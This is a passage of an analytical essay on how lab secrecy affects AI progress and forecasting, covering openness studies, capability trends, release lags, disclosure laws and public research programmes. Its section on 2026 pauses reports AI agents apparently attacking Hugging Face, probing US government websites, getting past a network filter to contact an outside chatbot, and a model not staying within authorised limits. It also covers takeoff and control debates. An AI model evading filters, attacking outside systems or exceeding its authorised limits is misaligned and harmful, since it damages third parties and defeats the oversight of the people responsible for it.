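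The increase happened only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated the telephone business, so a company with a free licence to make better telephone equipment may have had few customers to sell it to. Free knowledge might have a similarly uneven effect in AI. If the frontier labs published all their methods, a university with a few hundred chips still could not train a frontier model. Other companies with large data centres would gain the most, along with researchers whose problems need only small models.

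All of these studies measure how much more people do with existing knowledge when it becomes easier to access. The gains are substantial in every case. But only the work on mice examines whether openness reduced the supply of new inventions, and the scientists it covers had other sources of income.

A rough calculation shows why this gap in the evidence matters. Suppose secrecy reduces what a field gets from each dollar of research by 30 per cent, the top of Williams's range. If progress were proportional to spending, secrecy would still speed the field up if it raised spending by more than 43 per cent. Because scaling laws show diminishing returns, the increase would have to be larger than that. Anthropic's spending on compute almost quadrupled in a year, but nobody knows how much of that increase depended on secrecy.

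### A contest with early and late disclosure

Boudreau and Lakhani's *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015) examines how rules on sharing could affect both how hard people work and what they do with each other's results. The experiment, run on the programming contest platform TopCoder, randomly assigned 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists to separate groups and gave them two weeks to improve an algorithm for analysing biological data. The best performers in each group shared in prizes totalling $18,000. Under early disclosure, members of a group could see and reuse each other's attempts as soon as they submitted them, while under late disclosure they couldn't see any until the two weeks were over.

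Boudreau and Lakhani report that early disclosure produced better algorithms with less work than late disclosure. More people took part under late disclosure, and they put in more effort and tried a greater variety of approaches, but they spent much of that effort on poor ones. Under early disclosure, participants tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose smoothly until many were close to the best.

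Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early disclosure is better in general. They needed large groups to imitate a whole field, so they had few groups to compare. But they expect the trade-off to hold elsewhere, with early disclosure making it easier to build on others' work but reducing effort and variety.

The task also suited early disclosure because participants could score an attempt quickly and agreed on what counted as better. Much of the work in AI labs is similar, such as adjusting a training method to lower a small model's loss, and sharing would probably speed it up. But sharing could do harm where a good method looks bad for years, as neural networks did, because people who can see the leading method tend to copy it. Zollman found the same danger in his fully connected networks.

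Funders can remove part of the trade-off by paying in advance. Boudreau and Lakhani point out that laboratories in the Human Genome Project accepted daily release in return for stable funding. Their income did not depend on keeping the data secret, so having to publish it early gave them little reason to work less.

### Bostrom on openness in AI

In 2017 Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu still regularly published their latest AI research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined what would happen if developers became even more open. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He weighed arguments and did not measure effects.

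In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017), Nick Bostrom expected openness to spread existing techniques faster in the short run, because letting one more person use an algorithm costs almost nothing. He thought the effect would be small because so much was already public. The labs have since become more secretive, so opening their research now would probably make a larger difference than it would have in 2017.

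Bostrom distinguished a rule that makes everyone more open from one lab's decision to publish more when he considered a period long enough for new research. A general rule could reduce the profits that pay for research, but it could also reduce duplication and the cost of negotiating over patents. Firms would still have some reasons to do research, such as keeping their staff skilled enough to use other people's discoveries and profiting from a head start while competitors learn to copy a new idea. He could not tell whether progress would be faster or slower overall.

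He thought it more likely that one lab would speed up progress by opening its research for altruistic reasons, because other labs could use its results and would still have their own reasons to invest. But he also cited an economic model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions sometimes drive out a larger amount of commercial research. This risk is greatest when the free invention competes directly with a commercial product, and smaller for theory or better methods.

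In the long run, Bostrom worried more about how close the race between AI labs would be than about how fast research would move. If every lab has the same algorithms, labs differ mostly in compute and data, so more of them will be near the front. A leader then cannot stop to make its system safe without losing its place. He gives the example of a team that has built an extremely capable AI but needs six more months to develop and test a way of controlling it. In a close race, a less careful team would overtake it in that time. The same pressure would discourage a lab from using a safety method that made its system slower.

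Bostrom also argues that closed research favours large groups out of proportion to their size, because each group has to make all the necessary discoveries itself. In the earlier example with three discoveries, a lab with a 50 per cent chance of making each one makes all three 12.5 per cent of the time. A lab twice as large, with two independent chances at each discovery, makes all three 42 per cent of the time, more than three times as often. Secrecy can therefore encourage research to concentrate in fewer, larger labs. This would also make secrecy less wasteful, because colleagues inside each lab can share what they find.

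Bostrom's argument suggests a compromise in which labs stay open while advanced AI is far off and become secretive when it is close. The large American labs have roughly followed this path, though mainly for commercial reasons. The race has stayed almost as close, because findings still spread and even open developers are only months behind. Bostrom may be right that full openness would make it closer still, but the labs' secrecy so far has not given the leader the six-month lead in his example.

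### The acceleration since 2024

AI capabilities have improved faster since the labs became more secretive. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

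Progress sped up despite secrecy, but this does not show that secrecy helped, because much else changed over the same years. Anthropic spent about five times as much on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier. Labs also developed reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The pace of progress on the index rose from 8 points a year to 15, which is consistent with secrecy having either slowed progress or sped it up. If extra compute and the new methods would together have raised the pace to 18 points a year in an open field, then secrecy reduced it by 3 points. If they would have raised it only to 12, secrecy might have added 3 points by attracting more money.

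Secrecy and fast progress may also have a common cause. Once ChatGPT showed that people would pay for language models, companies had more reason to spend on AI and to hide what they learned. Progress would then have sped up as secrecy increased, even if secrecy had no effect on it.

The timing doesn't match closely either. Google and OpenAI became much more secretive in early 2023, about a year before the acceleration. Companies disclosed still less in 2025, but from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra the index rose about 16 points a year, almost the same rate as before. A delay between research and results could explain some of this, as could diminishing returns to compute.

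Part of the field was open. DeepSeek published its method for training reasoning models, and Meta released the weights of its best models for part of this period. To isolate the effect of secrecy, researchers would need to compare labs that differ only in how much they disclose, and there are too few frontier labs for that.

### When companies stop their own research

Secrecy also lets a few companies influence the pace of progress, because they can hold back work that nobody else can continue. If every method were public, other groups could carry on when one company stopped, but in a closed field they first have to discover what the leader already knows.

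Two leading companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then took a two-week break from the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced a narrower pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

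On September 20th, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

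At the end of the month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI could still learn from the model, though customers and outside researchers could not use it, so shelving the release did not slow research in the way a training pause would.

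The August pauses were too short to make much difference to the field. The capabilities index rises by 15 points a year, or about 0.6 points in two weeks, so even a two-week pause by every lab would have been hard to see. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it ended the hold on its largest run.

Anthropic's partial pause did not visibly reduce its spending. In the third quarter, which included the pause, the company spent more on compute and infrastructure than in the whole first half of the year. Investors still rushed to buy its shares in November.

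These events do not refute Bostrom's claim that a lab in a close race cannot risk stopping. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lead, so a leader could pause for that long and stay ahead, but a six-month pause would put it behind. OpenAI's September pause was a harder test than the one in August because it had no fixed end, and the company risked losing more of its lead the longer it lasted. Unless the labs agree to slow down together, any lab that pauses takes that risk alone.

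## What secrecy does to forecasting

To predict what a lab will achieve next year, a forecaster would want to know how much compute it has and how it divides that compute, which methods it uses, what its unreleased models can already do, and what it plans to build. The labs publish little of this, so outsiders have to estimate it from chips, products and leaks. For example, outsiders could not include the 2026 pauses in their forecasts until OpenAI and Anthropic announced them.

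### What outsiders can still see

Compute is the easiest to estimate, because data centres are large and few companies supply the chips. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

The compute behind a single model is harder to estimate. If a company doesn't report it, Epoch AI works it out from what hardware the company used and how, or calculates the number of arithmetic operations from the model's design and training data. If the company hides these details too, Epoch AI may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Nobody can use that estimate to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because the estimate already assumes that the two are related.

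Even a perfect estimate of a model's final training run would leave out most of the lab's research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Outsiders rarely learn what those experiments found.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists other information that only the companies hold: records of how people use their models, reports of safety incidents, the data and algorithms used for later training, and internal test results. The paper calls for giving outside researchers more access so that they can study safety. The internal test results would also be very useful to forecasters.

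Executives talk about their plans, but seldom in a form that anyone could check. In December 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). He also predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027. Anthropic's contracts for compute are better evidence because they have dates and prices, but they don't specify what the company will do with the chips.

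### GPT-5 and the missing hundredfold increase

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that, on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. That is about a million times as many as GPT-2 needed.

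GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training, the later stage in which labs reward a model for good answers. Labs had typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made post-training far more productive, so that tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

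Epoch AI illustrates the change with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a lab could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Tripling the post-training would then cost another $4 million, while tripling the pre-training would cost another $40 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

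OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time. It was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding, so it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

Before GPT-5 came out, a forecaster who relied on the old trend could have expected a much larger training run than OpenAI actually made. Afterwards, the same forecaster could have mistakenly concluded from the smaller run that progress was slowing, although Epoch AI considered GPT-5 the new state of the art. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that some people did come to expect advanced AI later than before. The post argues that GPT-5 could be a small step up from GPT-4 without progress having stalled.

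Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's total spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Meanwhile, the final training run probably shrank.

Secrecy only partly caused the confusion. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model eleven months before GPT-5, and DeepSeek had published a method for training such models seven months before. A careful outsider could therefore see that post-training was becoming more important, but not how OpenAI would divide its budget. Epoch AI, also an outsider, published its explanation within two months of GPT-5's release.

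Epoch AI also expected the savings to run out, because labs could increase post-training compute about tenfold every four months. In its illustration, post-training would use as much compute as pre-training after four months and ten times as much after eight. Further growth would then require a much larger total budget, so Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Unless OpenAI publishes the figures, outsiders can check that forecast only against another estimate.

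### How far behind a release lag puts outsiders

The release lag is the time between a lab gaining a capability and outsiders learning of it. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that length doubles every d months, a lag of L months means the lab's best model can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as outsiders think.

| Release lag | Length doubles every 4 months | Length doubles every 7 months |
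|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |

In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every four months. METR's longer record, which starts in 2019, gives about seven months. Suppose the four-month figure is right and the best public model can manage 12-hour tasks. If outsiders know only that a lab's best model is one to eight months ahead of the public one, the lab's model might manage tasks of anywhere from 14 to 48 hours.

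A changing lag can badly mislead outsiders who forecast the pace of progress, while a constant lag does little harm because they see the same trend a few months late. If the lag shrinks from six months to two over a year, outsiders see 16 months of progress in 12 and would think the length doubles every three months instead of every four. If the lag grows from two months to six, they see only eight months of progress and would estimate a doubling time of six months. They could mistake a change in a company's release schedule for a change in the speed of research.

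The lag between developing a model and releasing it varies. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and released the model seven months later, in March 2023. On 1 August 2026, it published ten new mathematical results from a model that Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, identifies as an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, at least 33 days after the internal version produced those results.

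### The model behind 722 manuscripts

Anyone who took Astra for the limit of what AI could do when OpenAI released it on 3 September was wrong, because OpenAI was already running a better model. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Yet on 1 September it had set an internal model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow, after hearing a rumour that two mathematicians had solved it. OpenAI says the model's agents reached a solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after they started. Three days later, OpenAI announced the result and described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

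Later that month OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The model was still not public on 29 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

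So outsiders heard of the model three days after it solved the problem and could read a large sample of its work a month later, but they had to wait at least 12 weeks to test it themselves. If mathematical ability also doubled every four months, a 12-week lag would put them behind by a factor of about 1.6. Nobody has shown that it does, and METR's figures come mostly from software tasks.

OpenAI disclosed more about these results than labs usually do about an unreleased model. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the number of problems attempted and estimates of the compute used. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. An advisory panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model and the prompts as well, but OpenAI did not name the model or release the prompts,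 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 372 groups of published results equal about 9 per cent of that number, but this is not a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and one group may answer several problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the problems that the model could not solve, for the sake of open science. This would also help forecasters, who could use the well-studied problems among them to set a meaningful test for the next model. Willison had noticed the same gap in August, when OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results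 but did not say how many other attempts had failed.

Missing details can also make progress look greater than it is. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem.

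On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, but the 1,147-page proof remained private, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof covers the first half of a prize problem. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the problem's official statement, guesses that a solution to the second half is "pretty far off" because no earlier work offers a starting point. His forecast is sensible given what is public, but OpenAI's staff could make a better-informed one if they have let the model try the second half.

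### Forecasts from the open years

AI forecasts were often terrible even when labs published most of their research, which suggests that secrecy is not the main reason for bad forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those that could still come true. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts predicted much the same dates as amateurs, though the research group AI Impacts later found an error in that comparison.

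Nearer goals were no easier to forecast. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model to solve 12.7 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but a Google model solved 50.3 per cent. They expected 57.1 per cent on a broad set of exam questions, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent.

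In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The typical expert said 8.6 per cent and the typical superforecaster 2.3 per cent. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, in a test that three former medallists graded.

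Just before that result, prediction markets put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of the year at under 20 per cent, on slightly stricter criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Traders seem to have assumed that a model would need special training on such proofs, but OpenAI said it had used a general method, which it did not explain. Secrecy probably contributed to this error, though traders also had a strong public clue, since a DeepMind system had come within one point of gold a year earlier.

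The open years are not a clean test, because even open labs usually published only finished work, not work in progress. Steinhardt's forecasters could read almost everything about existing models, but not about the Google model whose results would prove them wrong. Openness about methods is much less useful to forecasters if labs still release their latest results without warning.

People inside the labs can misjudge a model too. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5, according to Epoch AI. Josh You, an analyst there, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster. If so, OpenAI expected too much from a large training run even though it had the information that outsiders lack. It had predicted GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller runs, but predicting what customers will find useful is harder.

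Recent expert panels have also struggled to forecast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The institute defined AGI as an AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but in another report that year, it judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

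Forecasters have tended to predict human-level AI too early, at least in forecasts whose dates have passed, and to underestimate how much benchmark scores will rise over the next few years. More disclosure might correct the second error, since labs have often already begun the work that will raise those scores. It would do little to correct the first, because the labs do not know when they will reach human-level AI either.

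### Forecasting from outputs alone

A forecaster can ignore compute, methods and plans and still do well by extrapolating a broad measure of results. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. This comparison slightly favours the method, because Epoch AI estimated the rate with data up to December 2025, four months after GPT-5's score. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, was 14 points a year, so the trend has barely changed.

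A forecaster using the same method would have missed the acceleration of 2024. Adding the earlier 8 points a year to GPT-4's 125.8 points in March 2023 gives a prediction of 145 for August 2025. That is five points too low, or about four months of progress at the later pace. Better information about the labs' experiments with reasoning models might have helped, because a change appears in output trends only after it has happened.

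An average also hides jumps in particular skills. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of François Chollet's reasoning test, asks a system to work out the rules of small interactive games. The best score in March 2026 was about 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI reported 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, using software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. With the ARC Prize organisation's standard software, the model scored 62.7 per cent. Either score would have astonished a forecaster who had only the capability index, and nobody could have predicted from the index that a model would solve the Navier–Stokes problem that month.

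Aggregate progress has remained quite predictable while the labs have become more secretive. But governments and companies often need to forecast something narrower, such as when a model will be able to break into a well-defended network. Two models with the same overall score can differ greatly in that ability, and the lab that built a model may be the only one to have measured it.

### How much warning each arrangement gives

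A lone researcher or a small group may give forecasters no warning of an advance. In the image-recognition contest, the winner's error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011. Extending that trend in a straight line gives about 23.4 per cent for 2012, but Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reached 15.3 per cent. The contest and their method were both public, but forecasters had no way of knowing that three people in Toronto had made the method work on this problem.

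A state programme gives outsiders more warning than a company does, because its funders want to see a plan. The plan may be wrong, as those of Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative were, but outsiders can see when the programme misses its milestones. They also need to follow the right milestones. In 1996, the Human Genome Project's maps were a better guide to its progress than the share of DNA it had sequenced. But a wartime programme can be as secretive as any company, as the Manhattan Project was.

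Companies fall somewhere between a lone researcher and a state programme. They announce products with detailed test scores, and millions of customers then find out what the models can do. But their research plans are commercial secrets, which they can change without explanation. An outsider may be able to describe a company's current model accurately and still have little idea whether the next one will arrive in two months or ten.

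### Could a small project leap ahead?

All of this assumes that the most capable AI will come from an organisation large enough for forecasters to watch. In 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, debated that assumption on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*.

Yudkowsky thought that a small project might overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, because an AI that could improve its own design would become better at making further improvements. He also argued that a modest biological difference between humans and chimpanzees let humans build cities and rockets. If intelligence depends on a few deep insights, the first team to find the last of them might suddenly have a machine far more capable than anybody else's.

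Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that no small team could produce them all. He expected groups that specialise and trade to progress faster than a group working alone, and rivals to copy anything that worked. He compared the arrival of AI with the arrival of farming and industry. Each made the world economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world.

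Since then, each of them has been right about something. Models built on a single design, the transformer, learned to translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, which suggests that general abilities need fewer special-purpose parts than Hanson expected. But those abilities came from enormous amounts of data and compute, and leads have usually lasted months. On a smaller scale, Land's ARC-AGI-2 record relied on the large companies' models and lasted only days.

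Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, restated Yudkowsky's case in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*. He expects this leap to come from an undiscovered kind of AI rather than from large language models. It would learn more like a human brain and would not need vast data centres. His main evidence is the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and lets people invent sciences that nobody taught them. He guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, it might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach an AI that far surpasses humans. A team of 30 could do that in a year at most, if they could divide the work perfectly.

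In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had argued against expecting sudden leaps. He reasoned that before anyone builds a machine that transforms the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Investors and rivals will then rush in, and later improvements will come from a large and visible industry. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly replied to Byrnes that he expects people to find weak versions of a new method first and improve them gradually.

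The main question is whether an early, weak version would look valuable enough to attract attention. Most successful technologies fit Christiano's view, but neural networks looked unpromising for decades and then improved suddenly. If Byrnes is right, forecasters would have to search for obscure groups with unusual ideas, and the surveys of AGI projects found that difficult even when the groups published their work. The AI industry's record since 2012 favours Hanson and Christiano, but it can't refute Byrnes, because he predicts a break from it.

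### Disclosure laws and embedded evaluators

Governments have begun to require some disclosure from large AI developers. The governments' main concern is catastrophic risk rather than forecasting, and this affects what the companies must reveal.

| Measure | What it reveals | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | How the company manages catastrophic risks, and a summary of its risk assessment for each new model | The public | Once a year for the general policy; at release for each model |
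| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from models the company uses internally | The state's emergency office | Usually every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents | A state office | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | That a model has passed, or will pass, a compute threshold | The European Commission | Within two weeks |
| EU AI Act | A model's design, size, training data and compute | The European Commission | On request |
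| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company lets them examine | The evaluators | Potentially before release |

California's law took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, with the strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The quarterly summaries are the most interesting part for forecasting because they cover models that a company has not released. But they concern risks rather than general progress, and the state can keep them confidential. An official may also be relying on a summary that is three months old. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the lab's models could by then handle tasks 1.7 times as long.

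The reports that labs publish at release help people judge the released model more than the next one. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes a safety report in which OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on its own scale. OpenAI's staff had already been using the model, and the wording leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached that level earlier.

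The European Commission can learn more. The AI Act's threshold is a tenth of California's, and a company must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass that threshold, which may be before training ends. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. With these powers, its staff could have found out how much compute a model like GPT-5 used instead of estimating it. But they have to protect trade secrets, so the public may learn very little. The Act also mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so a lab that keeps a model for its own research may have far fewer obligations to the Commission.

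These thresholds would miss the small project that Byrnes fears, since it would have neither the compute nor the revenue to reach them. They also leave out the experiments on which OpenAI spent most of its compute in 2024, because they count only the compute that goes into a particular model, including post-training.

Embedded evaluators could see far more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators might test a model months before its release and see which experiments had failed. But the promises are voluntary, and a company could restrict what its evaluators examine or publish. If they are allowed to report only to the company, they could make it safer without improving anyone else's forecasts.

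Companies could help forecasters without revealing their methods by publishing their best internal models' scores on standard tests every few months, including the low scores. OpenAI took a small step in this direction in September, when it published measures of how much AI agents contribute to its research and said that companies should be required to track such progress publicly. It called the measures preliminary, and outsiders can't yet repeat them. Evaluators who already work inside the labs could run the standard tests on dates fixed in advance, so that a company could not wait for a flattering result.

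## Public programmes and proposals to pool frontier research

Governments could see more of frontier research by funding it themselves. Several now spend large sums on AI, but very little of that money goes to building frontier models.

### What the Genesis Mission pays for

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI. In the order, the White House (2025) compared the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. According to CBS News' *Trump signs executive order launching "Genesis" mission*, it was still unclear how the government would fund the programme.

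In July 2026, the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and the first 278 projects. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6 per cent succeeded.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a programme in which the Department of Energy provides a shared platform of data, computers and AI tools, and more than 15 agencies contribute to a list of scientific challenges. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs will use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on its health records and genetic data, so that disease can be detected earlier. NASA will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. Other challenges concern electricity grids, childhood cancer and the design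 of nuclear weapon components.

Genesis is a coordinated programme in how it sets goals and shares machines, but it treats AI as a tool for other sciences. None of its challenges is to build a general model that could compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its overall aim is to double America's research output. This is more like the aim of the 1970s energy programme than Apollo's, because nobody agrees on how to measure research output, so success will be hard to check.

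The White House announced further commitments to the Genesis Mission on 8 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* reports that eleven companies pledged AI tools and computing, including $1 billion from the chip-maker Nvidia, $500 million from its competitor AMD, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The Energy Department gave $159 million to 12 second-phase projects, or about $13 million each. The companies' figures may overstate what the pledges cost them, since a company can value its own products at the prices customers pay.

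The October package also funds people outside the usual institutions. According to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push*, companies and charities committed more than $310 million to a consortium for multidisciplinary research teams, in addition to a $1.5 billion National Science Foundation initiative for independent laboratories. These teams could in principle work on neglected approaches to AI, but a frontier lab spends several times that much on compute in a quarter.

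The same administration has ended or frozen thousands of other research grants. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned in January that the programme behind a grant he wanted to renew was ending. He then won Genesis funding because his laboratory was already developing AI to design synthetic genomes. A biologist with no use for AI in their work could not have done the same. If this happens often, Genesis will draw scientists in many fields towards one method at once, including in fields where nobody yet knows how much AI can help.

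### Britain's two labs

In March 2026 the British government invited bids for a laboratory to work on basic weaknesses of AI models, such as false statements and unreliable memory. It offered up to £40 million over six years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the peer review panel that assessed the bids.

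In June the UK government chose two laboratories instead of one and raised the total funding to £60 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*. If they share the money equally, each will get £5 million a year, plus time on public computers. Anthropic spent about £5 million on compute every three hours in the first half of 2026.

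University College London leads one of them, SOFAIR, which will develop open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware. Oxford leads the other, BOLD, whose goal is to build systems that learn more efficiently and adapt to new situations. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, accepts that Britain cannot win by outspending the largest companies and wants to find fundamentally new ways to build AI.

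This is a sensible use of a small budget, and it resembles what CIFAR did for neural networks. Six years is also longer than most grants last. But a new method may show little benefit until someone trains a large model with it, and neither laboratory could pay for that from its grant. The laboratories may therefore have to wait for a company or a much larger public computer to test their best ideas.

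### Computers for academics

Governments most often pool AI resources by sharing public computers. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers time on public supercomputers and credits for commercial services. The scheme still has no permanent legal basis, so a budget cut could end it. EuroHPC, a joint European body, shares supercomputers across the continent.

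*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examines whether the kind of support researchers get is related to the kind of AI research they do. Trišović and Sivaloganathan collected 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited large AI models, and identified funders from the acknowledgements. They used a language model to judge whether each paper merely mentioned an AI model, used it unchanged, or extended it by training it further or building on it.

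Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to extend a model and to use one with open weights. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to use open weights, and no more likely to use or extend any model. This does not prove that credits change what researchers do, because a researcher who already wants to use a closed model has a good reason to apply for its maker's credits. The study also could not identify a funder for almost half of the papers.

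Part of the companies' $2.4 billion for Genesis will come as credits, and scientists who use a closed model would depend on its maker, as Land did for his ARC-AGI-2 system.

### Models that outsiders can rebuild

A few groups have used public or charitable resources to build whole language models and publish how they did it. The table gives estimates of the training compute for three of these models, based on the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

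| Model | Builder | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
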